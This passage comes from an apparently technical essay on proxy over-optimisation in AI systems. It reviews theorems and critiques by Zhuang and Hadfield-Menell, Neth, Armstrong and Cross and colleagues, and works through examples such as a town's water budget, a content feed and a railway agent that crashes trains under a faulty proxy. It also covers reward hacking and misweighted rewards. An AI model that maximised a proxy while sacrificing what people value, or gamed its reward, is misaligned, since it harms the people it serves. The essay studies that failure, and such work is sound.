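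That figure depends heavily on the floor. Breaking even takes a budget of 14.5 with a floor of 2, and 50.5 with a floor of 0.5. With a floor of 0, no budget is large enough, because √(xy) is 0 whenever y is 0. Someone who argues that a system will make people rich enough to compensate for what it neglects needs to know how much of the neglected thing will remain, and whether anything can substitute for it.

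Growth that would have happened anyway belongs in the baseline. If the budget would have reached 20 without the system and people would have kept dividing it evenly, the baseline is 10, so the result of 5.39 is a loss.

A resource can also seem to grow because the assessor is looking at too small a part of people's lives. If a feed persuades its users to spend two hours a day on it instead of one, the attention available to the feed doubles, and every attribute of the feed may improve. But the day still has 24 hours, so the extra hour came from sleep, work or friends. Those are unmentioned attributes too, and the assessor has to include them before deciding that the resource has grown.

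### Finding the resource and testing whether it binds

Starting from the omitted attributes is usually easier than starting from a list of resources. For each attribute, the assessor can ask what keeps it at its present level, and whether the system could use that to raise the proxy. The diversity of a feed depends on screen space and users' attention. In a hospital that rewards short waiting times, patients' follow-up care depends mainly on staff hours. A farm paid by the tonne could plough up its hedgerows to use the land for crops. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant where an AI agent buys the ingredients from a limited budget, so spending more on each customer's food leaves less money for serving more meals.

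A resource *binds* if having a little more of it would raise the proxy. Queues, overtime and high prices are signs that it does, while empty rooms and idle machines are signs that it doesn't. A more direct test is to supply a little extra and see whether the proxy rises. If a hospital gets one more nurse and waiting times don't change, nursing hours are probably not what limits them, and the hospital has little to gain by taking nurses away from follow-up care.

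The assessor also has to check whether the resource can move from one use to the other. A surgeon's free afternoon is of little use to a ward that is short of nurses. If a hospital may spend a grant only on follow-up care, that grant is a separate budget for as long as people enforce the rule.

Even when a resource is fully used and can be moved between attributes, the system might not take it from the omitted attribute. To find out, the assessor can keep the resource fixed, make the system pursue the proxy harder, and measure the omitted attribute before and after. For an AI agent, this would mean keeping its computing budget the same, giving more weight to the evaluated qualities, and checking whether the unevaluated ones get worse. Wang and Huang propose similar controlled experiments for future work, which would vary the agent's budget, its rewards and the number of qualities evaluated.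 Somebody has to measure the omitted attribute at least once, though, and the designers may have left it out because they couldn't measure it.

The result may also change with scale. Suppose a data centre has 100 machines and its other users need 60 of them. A trial of a new system on 20 machines leaves enough for them. If the trial goes well and the owner expands the system to 70 machines, the other users lose half of the machines they need. An assessor would correctly conclude from the trial that there were enough machines for everyone, but that conclusion wouldn't hold for the larger deployment.

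## Checking whether returns diminish

Moving a resource away from something people value can still benefit them overall. Suppose a town divides 10 units of water a day between its farms, which get x, and its homes, which get y. The farms now get 2 and the homes get 8. A system that maximises x will move water from the homes to the farms for as long as it can. Whether that harms the town depends on how much good a unit of water does in each place, and how this changes as the homes run dry.

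Let true utility be ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. The more you already have of x or y, the less another unit adds, which economists call *diminishing returns*. For example, going from 1 unit to 2 is worth as much as going from 4 to 8. For comparison, the table also includes a true utility of 2x + y, under which a unit on the farms is always worth twice as much as a unit in the homes.

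| Farms (x) | Homes (y) | ln x + ln y | 2x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 15 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 | 18 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 19.9 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 19.99 |

With diminishing returns, true utility peaks when each side has 5 units. It falls back to its starting level when the farms have 8, which is the break-even point, and then keeps falling without limit, since ln y goes to minus infinity as y approaches 0. With constant returns, each unit the system moves adds 1 to true utility, until the homes have no water at all. Constant returns are implausible for water, but they might hold for two crops that the town sells abroad.

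With constant returns, every step along a fixed budget has the same effect as the first, so the town could run the system for a week and learn whether to keep it. The proxy could still be a bad one. If true utility were x + 2y, every unit moved to the farms would lose a point, and the town would go from 18 to 10. With diminishing returns, a trial that moved 3 units would show a gain of 0.45, but if the town then kept the system, it would end up without drinking water.

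### Sensitivity

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express diminishing returns through the *sensitivity* of an attribute, which they define as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

The numerator is the rate at which true utility rises with attribute i, and the denominator is the rate at which raising that attribute uses up the resource. Sensitivity is the gain in true utility per unit of resource used on the attribute. In the town, each unit of water uses one unit of the budget, so the sensitivities are 1/x for the farms and 1/y for the homes. At the start they are 0.5 and 0.125, so the first drop of water the system moves does four times as much good on the farms as it did in the homes. At (5, 5) both are 0.2. At (8, 2) the farms' sensitivity is 0.125 and the homes' is 0.5, so moving more water to the farms loses four times as much utility as it gains.

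Sensitivity can also fall when people still value every addition equally. In Neth's world, where true utility is x + y, each level of happiness adds 1 to utility but uses twice as much of the budget as the level before. The sensitivity of happiness is 1/(2^x ln 2), which is about 0.36 at level 2, 0.18 at level 3 and 0.09 at level 4. Economists would call this rising opportunity cost.

The two causes are hard to tell apart because which one you see depends on the units. If a = 2^x and b = 2^y are the amounts of the budget that happiness and beauty use, then true utility is log₂ a + log₂ b and the limit is a + b ≤ 20. This is the town example with twice as much water. So if someone claims that people value each extra point of well-being as much as the last, an assessor should also ask how much of the budget each extra point uses.

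A constant sensitivity for the proxy's own attribute doesn't rule out harm either. Suppose that true utility in the town is 2x + ln y, so that returns diminish only in the homes. The farms' sensitivity is always 2, but the homes' sensitivity, 1/y, is greater than 2 once they have less than half a unit. True utility therefore peaks when the farms have 9.5 units and then falls without limit. But the peak is 18.3, compared with 6.1 at the start, and true utility only falls back to 6.1 when the homes have less than a millionth of a unit. In practice, the system might never do net harm.

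### When a loss is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem *u-costly* if optimising the proxy takes true utility to u or lower in the end, whatever route the system takes. Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which this happens for every u:

Two conditions are equivalent. The first is that, for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. The second is that, for every number u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy, and every attribute k that the proxy omits, there is a number B such that the problem is u-costly whenever the floor for k is below B.

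A set of states is *compact* if it has a limited extent in every direction and includes its own edges. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely explain this as meaning that changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. In Neth's world, the feasible states worth at least 4 form a lens-shaped region between the line x + y = 4 and the budget. Its tips are at about (4.26, −0.26) and (−0.26, 4.26). The region extends below zero because the definition of compactness ignores the floors.

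The lens also shows why the theorem holds. Its tip, at (4.26, −0.26), has the most happiness of any feasible state worth at least 4, so any feasible state with more happiness is worth less than 4. If beauty can fall below −0.26, a system that maximises happiness will lower beauty further, use the freed budget to get past the tip, and stay past it. The general proof works the same way. Compactness guarantees that the proxy has a maximum among the feasible states worth at least u. If the floor is low enough, the system can exceed that maximum by lowering the omitted attribute a little more and raising a mentioned one. Every feasible state with a higher proxy value is worth less than u.

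In the theorem, B comes last, so it can depend on u, on the proxy and on the omitted attribute. In this world, B is −0.26 for a level of 4, −4.32 for a level of 0, and about −104 for a level of −100. No single world with fixed floors gets arbitrarily bad, because true utility can't be lower than it is when every attribute is at its floor. The "arbitrarily low overall utility" in the abstract of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* therefore can't describe one such world. Under the theorem, for any level, however low, some floor would let the system take people down to it. Only one omitted attribute needs a low floor, and it can be any of them. Neth restates the theorem in a weaker form, in which only some omitted attribute has this property.

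The town example with logarithmic utility shows the mechanism but falls outside the theorem. The theorem requires true utility to be defined for all real numbers, and zero and negative amounts have no logarithm. Measuring each amount by its logarithm solves this. If p = ln x and q = ln y, true utility is p + q and the limit is e^p + e^q ≤ 10, and both are defined for any real p and q. When the homes' water falls from 0.1 to 0.01 units, q falls by 2.3, and it can keep falling indefinitely as the water approaches zero.

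The content feed has a more serious problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that it meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but its cost is the sum of the squared attributes, which rises when an attribute falls below zero. Moving well-being from 0 to −1 would therefore use attention instead of freeing it. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, the system stops with those two at 7.07 and the others at 0, however low their floors are, and true utility ends at 14.14. That is a loss for a feed that started with diversity and well-being at 7 and the other two at 1, where true utility was 16, but a gain of 2.14 for a feed that started with all four at 3. The feed can therefore show over-optimisation and a net loss, but not the unlimited loss in the theorem.

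### Three conditions that are easier to check

Nobody can inspect the set of all feasible states worth at least u, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions on the individual attributes. Their Proposition 1 is that the set is compact for every u if:

1. the sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute rises, and tends to zero;
2. U and C are both *additively separable*, meaning that each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute apiece;
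3. raising any attribute by one unit always costs at least some fixed positive amount, η, of the resource.

The proof is easier to follow if we measure each attribute by how much of the resource it uses, as we did with happiness and beauty. The second condition allows this because it lets us calculate each attribute's use separately. The limit becomes a fixed total, and an attribute's sensitivity becomes the slope of true utility with respect to that attribute. If the world keeps moving in one direction for ever, some attribute has to fall, or the total would exceed the limit. As the other attributes rise, the gain in true utility from each further unit of resource shrinks towards zero and eventually drops below some number b. Each unit taken from the falling attributes lowers true utility by at least some larger number a, because their sensitivity can't decrease as they become scarcer. The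 rising attributes can use no more than the falling ones release, apart from whatever was idle at the start. Each further unit therefore lowers true utility by at least a − b, and eventually the world is worth less than u. The third condition ensures that an attribute that keeps falling keeps releasing the resource.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Neth's world violates the third condition, because once beauty is ten levels below zero, lowering it by another level frees less than a thousandth of a unit. Yet its sets are all compact.

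The second condition is the easiest to overlook. Suppose x and y are now the amounts of water from a river and a reservoir, the total is still 10, and people care only about the total, so true utility is ln(x + y). A system that maximises river water at the expense of the reservoir does no harm, because one replaces the other and true utility stays at ln 10. But returns diminish for each source when the other is held fixed, so an assessor who examined one attribute at a time would wrongly predict a loss.

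### A world without compactness

Neth gives a simple case in which compactness fails. True utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. Returns are constant, with a sensitivity of 1 for x and 2 for y. The states (−2, 3), (−4, 4) and (−6, 5) are all feasible and all worth 4, and the pattern continues indefinitely, so the set of feasible states worth at least 4 is unbounded. A system that maximises y drives x to its floor, which also maximises true utility. Lowering the floor lets the system reach a higher true utility.

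A proxy can still be unsafe in such a world. If the designers had chosen x as the proxy, the system would have driven y to its floor, and true utility would have ended at 5 plus that floor, which can be arbitrarily low. When compactness fails, Theorem 2 implies only that at least one incomplete proxy avoids the unlimited loss. To prove this half of the theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct such a proxy and a route along which it rises as far as it can while true utility keeps returning to u or higher, but the designers of a real system may have picked a different proxy.

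### When going all out is right

With constant returns, even a system that is unsure what people want can be right to pursue one goal and ignore another. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, imagines a robot on a row of three squares. Each turn, it can stay where it is or move one square. Its designers want it on either the left square or the right one, and each turn it spends on the correct square is worth 1. The robot assigns a 50.1 per cent probability to the left square being correct. Its best plan is to go there and stay, which is worth 0.501 a turn on average. If it walked back and forth instead, it would spend half its time on the centre square and average 0.25.

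Someone who cares only about the right-hand square should agree to the rule that the robot backs the likelier goal, if asked before anyone knows which goal the robot will find more likely. An even chance of having the robot on the right for good is better than having it there a quarter of the time. This holds even though a difference of 0.2 percentage points decides everything, which makes this look like a bad case of over-optimisation.

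*When Goodharting is optimal* then makes the returns diminish. After n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1), which with natural logarithms is 0.30 after 10 turns and 0.13 after 1,000. If both goals have some probability and later turns count for less than earlier ones, the best plan now visits both squares infinitely often. Armstrong concludes that people fear the single-minded pursuit of a proxy partly because they know that their own values have diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than one with both. He expects that if two small changes together leave the world as good as it was, making both a million times larger will typically leave it much worse. Similarly, at the town's best point, (5, 5), moving a thousandth of a unit from the homes to the farms makes practically no difference, but moving 4 units lowers true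 utility from 3.22 to 2.20.

How fast returns diminish also matters. If the robot were 99 per cent sure of the left square, a turn on the right would be worth at most 0.01, and the value of a turn on the left falls that low only after more than 10⁴² turns. The robot would still visit the right square infinitely often, but it wouldn't start until then. A reader of the post commented that the exact shape of diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that getting the rate wrong may lead to milder versions of the same problem.

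A compromise can be best even when returns don't diminish. In another version, with constant returns, Armstrong adds a square that gives the left goal 0.7 a turn and the right goal 0.5. The undecided robot goes there because the square is worth about 0.60 to it, compared with 0.50 on the left. It gives up the last 0.3 of the left goal and gains 0.5 of the right, which is another case of rising opportunity cost.

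The robot balances the two goals because its objective includes both. A designer can't get the same result by building diminishing returns into a proxy that omits one of them. If the town's system maximised ln x instead of x, it would still send all the water to the farms, because ln x is highest where x is highest. Similarly, Armstrong's conditions for not worrying unduly include both that the system takes diminishing returns into account and that what people really want is among the goals it considers.

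### What the assumptions contribute

One of the anonymous reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where *Consequences of Misaligned AI* appeared, thought the results were correct but the assumptions very strong. The reviewer said that the assumptions that everything strictly increases with every attribute were "doing a lot of work", and that a hasty reader could think the paper proved more than it did. On this reading, Theorem 2 is close to the truism that moving the world ever further must make it ever worse, unless there is some way to do so without making it ever worse. The reviewer also called additive separability "an incredibly strong assumption" and suggested using a linear true utility and a convex cost function instead, with pictures. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agreed, the reviewer raised the score to 7.

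The complaint about separability applies only to Proposition 1, since Theorem 2 doesn't require separability. The reviewer wondered whether the separable results were just distorted linear ones, but guessed that this wasn't quite true. It is very nearly true for Proposition 1, because if we measure each attribute by what it adds to true utility, true utility becomes a plain sum, and the condition that sensitivity never increases becomes the condition that cost is convex.

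The objection to strict increase is more serious, but because of what the theorem assumes about cost, not true utility. The half of Theorem 2 that predicts harm doesn't use the assumption that people always want more of everything. It does need cost to rise strictly with every attribute, which means that lowering an omitted attribute always frees some of the resource, however low that attribute already is. Few real resources are like that. Once the town's homes have no water, the system can't take any more from them. The model represents such a limit as a floor, so how bad things get depends heavily on where the floors are.

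This is Neth's first objection. He calls compactness too weak because the theorem shows only that optimising a proxy would be harmful if some floor were low enough, and the actual floor may not be that low. For example, compactness holds in his second world, but the floor on beauty still prevents a net loss.

His other objection is that compactness is too strong, because it excludes every true utility that is *bounded below*, meaning that there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worth less than 0, then for u = 0 the set in the theorem contains every state that satisfies the cost constraint. That set is unbounded, because the theorem ignores floors and lowering an attribute never breaks the constraint. Compactness therefore fails, but harm is still possible. Neth maps the true utility of his example into the range from 0 to 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)). People who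 start at (3, 3) end in the same state as before, and their utility falls from 0.998 to 0.986.

Neth is right that showing a loss doesn't require compactness for every u, but most of the argument still holds under a weaker requirement. The half of the theorem that predicts harm works for one level at a time, and the only level that matters for a deployment decision is the baseline. So it is enough that the feasible states at least as good as the baseline form a compact set. In the squeezed version of the first world, these are the states with x + y ≥ 6, the same set as before, with tips at (4, 2) and (2, 4). The set is compact, and a floor for beauty anywhere below 2 guarantees a loss. This weaker requirement also depends only on how the states are ranked, not on the numbers we assign to them. The assessor still has to find out where the floor is, which Neth's own conditions avoid by comparing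 the end state with the starting state directly.

Other work confirms that a loss doesn't require unbounded utility. Cross and colleagues prove all their results for bounded value functions. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. The agent's proxy matches the first three values but gives the crash a value of 1, so the agent crashes the trains. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues limit true reward to between −1 and 1. They show that a highly capable agent will fall below a safety threshold, which can be as high as their baseline, unless its proxy contains a certain amount of information about what the designer wants. The amount needed grows as good outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring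 about. They also make a strong assumption, that knowing the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of the others. But neither argument relies on diminishing returns, so finding that returns are constant doesn't rule out every kind of harm.

### Looking for diminishing returns

An assessor who can judge true utility even roughly can find out whether returns diminish before any harm is done, by comparing the gains from equal steps. As the town moves one unit at a time from the homes to the farms, the gains are 0.27, 0.13 and 0.04. The third step still helps, but the gains have shrunk so quickly that the next will probably do harm. Three equal gains would suggest constant returns, at least over the range the town has tried.

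For resources with increasing returns, the order is reversed, and true utility falls before it rises. Half a bridge is useless, so a town that splits its money between two bridges may benefit from neither. Suppose that true utility is x² + y² and that the town again starts at (2, 8) with a budget of 10. As the system moves the budget towards x, true utility falls from 68 to 50 at (5, 5), returns to 68 at (8, 2), and reaches 100 at (10, 0). A short trial would count against this system even though it would eventually leave the town better off. But if the floor for y were 3, the system would have to stop at (7, 3), where true utility is 58, and the town would be worse off than at the start.

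Most of the damage in the town occurs when an omitted attribute is almost gone, and small changes from the present state provide little evidence about that. The assessor can look for places or times where the attribute was already scarce. Records of how people coped with past droughts, for example, might show what it is like to live on half a unit of water, which the assessor can't learn from homes that have always had between 5 and 8 units.

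## Comparing the end state with the starting state

An assessor can predict a loss without knowing how quickly returns diminish. If an omitted attribute will end up at its minimum, the assessor can compare today's world with the possible worlds where that attribute is at its minimum. Neth proposes replacing compactness with two conditions based on such comparisons.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

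*Minimal Balance* holds when every feasible state that maximises true utility has at least one unmentioned attribute above its floor. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications and ignores their significance. Minimal Balance holds here if the best department that its resources allow would still publish some significant work, even though its research might benefit from many more papers that were slightly less significant.

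A system that maximises the proxy ends with every attribute the proxy omits at its minimum (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Theorem 1). Under Minimal Balance, no such state is the best one, so the system causes an ideal loss, meaning a shortfall from the best state. The end state may still be a great improvement on the starting state. Minimal Balance does not depend on the starting state, which is why it holds both in the world where Neth's system did harm and in the one where it did good.

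Research on reward hacking has a similar gap. A proxy is *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, it gives a higher score to the one with less true reward. Marklund and colleagues point out that we can't infer from this whether the policy the agent ends up with is beneficial or detrimental.

To support Minimal Balance, Neth compares the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed resource, with the proxy representing only some of them. He thinks the best bargain wouldn't leave all the omitted attributes with nothing. But the condition can fail if increasing an omitted attribute uses enough of the resource. In one of his examples, true utility is x + 2y, the proxy omits x, and the limit is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20. Raising x from 0 to 1 uses 8 of the 20 available units, as much as raising y from 3 to 4, and adds only half as much to true utility. The best feasible state has x at its minimum of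 0, and a system that maximises y will reach that state.

*Actual Balance* is a stronger condition. It holds when some unmentioned attribute k is above its floor in the starting state, s₀, and

U(s) < U(s₀) for every feasible state s with sₖ = bₖ,

where bₖ is the floor for k. In the department's case, this means that some of its present papers are significant, and that if none were, its research would be worse than it is now however many papers it published.

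The system ends with k at its minimum, and every feasible state with k at its minimum is worse than the starting state, so the system ends with a loss. Because true utility is continuous, it must drop below its starting level before the end, though it may rise first.

The argument also applies to a proxy that people don't value at all, since Theorem 1 only requires the proxy to increase with the attributes it includes. Suppose people care only about x, and the system maximises y, which uses the same resource. No state is worse than one with x at its minimum, so Actual Balance holds whenever x starts above that minimum.

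Actual Balance needs only an ordering of states from worse to better. Neth proves that it still holds after any change to the utility numbers that keeps the states in the same order, whereas compactness may not. The ordering can leave some pairs of states unranked. People who can't decide between two feeds may still agree that both are better than a feed with no diversity, and the assessor may need only that comparison.

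The model predicts only the end state, not how fast the system reaches it. A system may therefore do good for years before the loss occurs, and someone may stop it before then. Neth adds that other forces may keep the omitted attributes from reaching their floors, though he thinks it unwise to rely on that.

### How much Actual Balance assumes

One reviewer summarised the main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell as showing, roughly, that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some region of the space is arbitrarily bad. A similar complaint could be made about Actual Balance, the assumption that every state with k at its floor is worse than today. Theorem 1 shows that the system ends in one of those states, so assuming they are all worse comes close to assuming the conclusion.

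The Actual Balance condition is still useful because it lets an assessor judge a single attribute instead of working out where the system will end up, which depends on the exact proxy and limit. But somebody still has to show that the condition holds for that attribute, and this is most of the work.

In the content feed example, the four attributes are revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being. Their squares can total at most 100, and the proxy is the sum of the first two. If every attribute has a floor of 0, maximising the proxy takes true utility to 2√50 ≈ 14.1.

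Suppose the chronological feed is at (3, 3, 6, 6), with the attributes in the order just given. The squares add up to 90, so 10 units are unused. The table assumes the system uses the unused units first and then lowers diversity and well-being together.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
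| Idle budget spent | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Peak | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Break-even | 6.68 | 2.32 | 13.36 | 18 |
| Proxy's optimum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Most of the proxy's rise does no net harm. The proxy climbs from 6 to 13.36 before true utility returns to its starting value of 18, and the last 0.78 points of proxy lower true utility by 3.86 points. A feed that starts at (3, 3, 3, 3) has a true utility of 12. On the same kind of route, its true utility rises to 18.8 and then falls to 14.1, staying above its starting value.

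The four attributes have the same role in both true utility and the limit, so if the proxy is a plain sum, optimising any pair of them leads to a true utility of 14.1. The losses that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report for all six pairs are therefore one result, which depends on the feed having started above 14.1.

The better feed satisfies Actual Balance for diversity. With diversity at 0, the other three attributes can share the whole budget, but their highest possible total is 17.3, at 5.77 each, which is less than 18. Any proxy that omits diversity will therefore leave people worse off, even if the designers add well-being to it.

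A feed that starts at (3, 3, 5, 5), with a true utility of 16, doesn't satisfy Actual Balance, because feasible states with no diversity and plenty of well-being are worth up to 17.3. This system would never choose those states, since it sacrifices both attributes, and optimising the original proxy still lowers the feed's utility to 14.1. Actual Balance is therefore sufficient for a loss but not necessary. A weaker condition also guarantees a loss, namely that every feasible state with *all* the unmentioned attributes at their floors is worse than the starting state. The best such state is worth 14.1, so the feed meets this condition. Adding well-being to the proxy would turn the feed's loss of 1.9 into a gain of 1.3.

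Even the weaker condition can miss a loss, because the system may divide resources badly among the attributes the proxy includes. If the proxy weights revenue five times as heavily as engagement quality, the system ends with revenue at about 9.8 and engagement quality at about 2.0. True utility is then 11.8, slightly below the 12 of the poorer feed, even though the best state without diversity and well-being is worth more than 12.

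Applying Actual Balance to the feed also requires floors of at least 0, because below zero the sum of squares violates the model's assumption about cost. Suppose that diversity can fall to −5. That would leave 75 units for the other three attributes, which could reach 5 each, so true utility would be at most 10. The feed at (3, 3, 3, 3) is worth 12, so it satisfies Actual Balance, which would normally imply that optimisation leaves it worse off. Its true utility still rises to 14.1, because the system leaves diversity at 0 and Theorem 1 no longer applies. The best feasible state is worth 20, so optimising this proxy can never reduce true utility by more than 5.9.

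### Establishing it for one attribute

To establish Actual Balance for a real attribute, the assessor has to find its floor by asking what would stop it from falling further. Suppose a law keeps diversity and well-being in the better feed from falling below 2. The system then ends with revenue and engagement quality at 6.78 each and true utility at 17.6, a loss of 0.4. If both floors are above 2.32, there is no loss.

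Then the assessor has to imagine the best world in which the attribute is at its floor, with all the resources it used going to the other attributes. Comparing today with a badly run world that lacks the attribute would prove nothing. An optimistic guess at the best world is enough, because if today is better than that guess, the condition holds. Neth suggests that no increase in publications could make up for a complete lack of significance. This is hard to verify, but a department's members need only compare their present research with the largest number of trivial papers its limited staff could write.

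For some attributes, people reject such exchanges altogether. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) argues that AI systems should treat some objectives as constraints, which rule out actions before any weighing, and leave qualities such as fluency and concision as preferences. Suppose people rank every state that violates a constraint below every state that satisfies them all. Then Actual Balance holds, without any calculation, if today's state satisfies the constraints and an omitted attribute violates one of them at its floor. The condition concerns only what happens at that floor, so it can hold even though people often trade away a little of something they call non-negotiable, as they do with road safety when they raise speed limits.

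Strongly diminishing returns establish Minimal Balance but not Actual Balance. Wang and Huang use an *Inada condition*, a standard assumption in economics that the gain per unit of a resource given to any quality grows without limit as the amount given approaches zero. The best allocation then gives something to every quality, whereas without the assumption it may give some of them nothing. Suppose that true utility is √x + √y and that x and y share a budget of 10. The assumption holds, and the best state is (5, 5). A system that maximises x ends at (10, 0), where true utility is 3.16. People who started at (2, 2) had 2.83, so they gain. Actual Balance depends on how much people lose in total when y disappears. If true utility is √(xy), it falls to zero when y does, so Actual Balance holds from any start at which people have some of both.

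Neth also appeals to Chesterton's Fence, the principle that you shouldn't remove a fence until you know why somebody put it there. He thinks things are the way they are for some reason, so we shouldn't change them radically when we can't measure everything that matters. This is most convincing when people have deliberately spent scarce resources on the unmeasured attribute. Even then, their spending shows only that they prefer a little more of it to a little more of something else, and losing all of it would be a much larger change. The argument is also weak in places that are badly off through neglect, which is where a system that pursues one thing at the expense of another is most likely to help.

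If the world would change without the system, the assessor should replace s₀ with the state people would otherwise have reached. The condition is then easier to satisfy in an improving world, because the states at the floor are compared with a better state than s₀.

### Proxies that include everything

Adding the missing attributes to the proxy doesn't remove the danger, because the proxy may still trade them off at the wrong rates. Cross and colleagues use the term *tradeoff proxy* for a continuous proxy that increases with every attribute.

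In the restaurant example, training has given the agent a goal that depends on both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, and the agent has accurate data on both. At one end of the Pareto frontier, the agent spends its whole budget on serving as many meals as possible, and nobody enjoys them. Some tradeoff proxy is highest at this point, even though it always increases with customer satisfaction when the number of meals stays the same.

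This follows from their theorem that some tradeoff proxy takes true utility down to a chosen level if and only if the frontier contains a state at or below that level. The "only if" direction holds because a system that maximises a tradeoff proxy always ends on the frontier, since anywhere else it could raise one attribute without lowering another. If every frontier state is above the chosen level, the system can't take true utility down to it.

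For the other direction, Cross and colleagues have to show that any frontier state can be the unique optimum of some tradeoff proxy. With two attributes, we can draw an L on a graph with its corner at a frontier point, one arm going straight up and the other straight right. Every other point on the L has more of one attribute and no less of the other, so it is infeasible. If we tilt the arms slightly, so that the vertical one leans left as it rises and the horizontal one slopes down to the right, the L still meets the feasible states only at its corner, provided the tilt is small enough. The proof then constructs a proxy that has the same value all along the tilted L and higher values only beyond it, where nothing is feasible.

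A proxy of this shape can lead to outcomes that no weighted sum would, whatever its weights. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) gives an example with two attributes and three feasible points, (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The point (1, 1) is on the frontier because each of the other points is worse on one attribute. But if two weights add up to 1, at least one of them is a half or more, so one of the other points scores at least 1.5 while (1, 1) scores 1. Optimising a weighted sum therefore never leads to (1, 1), though optimising a proxy based mainly on the smaller of the two attributes would. An assessor who knows that the proxy is a weighted sum may therefore be able to rule out some of the bad outcomes that the theorem allows.

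In the feed, a proxy that includes all four attributes can still do harm if its weights are wrong. Suppose revenue and engagement quality each get w times the weight of each of the other two. The better feed, which started at 18, ends up worse off if w is greater than about 2.9. The poorer feed, which started at 12, improved under the plain sum of revenue and engagement quality, but it ends up worse off if revenue alone gets more than about 14.4 times the weight of each of the others. As the weight on revenue grows, true utility approaches 10. Because that is the value of the worst frontier state, no tradeoff proxy could harm a feed that started below 10.

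Wrong weights don't guarantee a loss as an omission can. If Actual Balance holds for diversity, every proxy that omits diversity eventually does harm. No similar condition makes every tradeoff proxy harmful, because true utility is itself a tradeoff proxy, and maximising it can't leave people worse off than a feasible starting state. An assessor who finds a bad state on the frontier has shown that some proxy would lead there, but still has to check whether the system's own proxy would.

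How wrong a proxy's weights must be for it to fail depends on the environment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only for reaching something else, or try to move on to the terminal goal. In its main example, even a small proxy reward for the instrumental goal can make staying there the best policy under the proxy. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the term *misweighting* for a proxy that includes the right things but gets their relative importance wrong, such as in a traffic control task where the true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which affects carbon emissions. Across the paper's nine tasks, agents are trained on a proxy and evaluated on the true reward. The results are evidence that such proxies fail, but they don't show that deploying the agents is worse than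 not deploying them, because a policy with low true reward may still be better than no policy.

Cross and colleagues also note that a tradeoff proxy rarely leads to the worst feasible state. In the restaurant example, the worst state might be serving no meals and satisfying nobody, which is far from the frontier. The worst feasible state can be on the frontier only if no other feasible state is at least as good, or at least as bad, in every respect. They call worlds where this holds possible but not very natural.

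### Proxies that are almost always right

The other two results in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* leave out the attributes and concern how often a proxy can disagree with people before it could lead to the worst possible outcome. In the finite version, people and the agent each give every state a value between 0 and 1, and training limits the share of states on which they disagree. Suppose there are 1,000 states. If people consider none of them perfect, a single disagreement is enough, because the agent may give the worst state a value of 1, as in the railway example. If people give 50 of the states a value of 1 and use at least three different values overall, the agent must get all 50 wrong as well as the worst state, since otherwise it would rank at least one perfect state as highly as anything else. What Cross and colleagues call a catastrophic proxy therefore requires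 at least 51 errors in this case.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because a proxy counts as catastrophic only if every way of optimising it leads to the worst outcome. The definition doesn't cover an agent that gives both a perfect state and the worst state a value of 1, and so might choose either.

In the continuous version, the world has infinitely many states, and training guarantees that the agent and people rarely disagree by more than some tolerance on states that testers draw at random. A catastrophic proxy still exists, however small the tolerance and however rare the disagreements. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a very narrow spike to people's values at the worst state, along with some smaller changes. Testers will almost never land on the spike, but a system that searches for the highest value will go to it.

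They concede that this proxy isn't particularly natural, and they have no results on how likely training is to produce a harmful one. Estimating this would require a probability distribution over the proxies training might produce. One candidate would make simpler proxies more likely, since some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions. But a function's simplicity depends on the computer used to describe it, and the choice of computer can make a given proxy's probability arbitrarily large or small.

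Marklund and colleagues treat the proxy as random in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, so their model can address how likely a bad outcome is. They assume that, once we know what the designer wants, the proxy provides no further information about how the environment works. This assumption fits a designer who writes down an objective without seeing what it leads to, but not one who revises a proxy after watching what the system does, because what that designer learns about the environment affects the final proxy.

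## Checking how the proxy's errors relate to true utility

An assessor who can't list everything a proxy omits can still study the mistakes it makes. The proxy's score for an outcome, M, is the outcome's true utility, U, plus an error, X:

M = U + X.

A system that optimises the proxy produces more high-scoring outcomes. Some of these are good, and others score highly only because of errors in the proxy. Whether people gain depends on how this mix changes as the system selects harder for high scores.

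### The first step

Suppose the reference policy produces outcome x with probability π(x). We can gradually favour outcomes with high scores M(x) by multiplying each probability by e^(βM(x)) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Nothing changes when β is 0, and as β grows, probability moves towards the outcomes with the highest scores. Statisticians call this *exponential tilting*.

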